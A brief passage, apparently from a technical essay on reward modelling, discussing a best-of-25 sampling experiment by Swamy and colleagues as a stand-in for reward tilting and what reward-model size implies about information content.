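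Swamy and colleagues' experiment with 25 samples is the closest to tilting a reference model by rewards of different sizes. They kept the sample that the reward model scored highest, which shifts the reference model toward high rewards much as a tilt does, and measured the win rate of the result. The win rate was flat for reward models from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. But even the smallest takes 22 billion bits, so the results don't show how much a reward of a thousand bits would explain.
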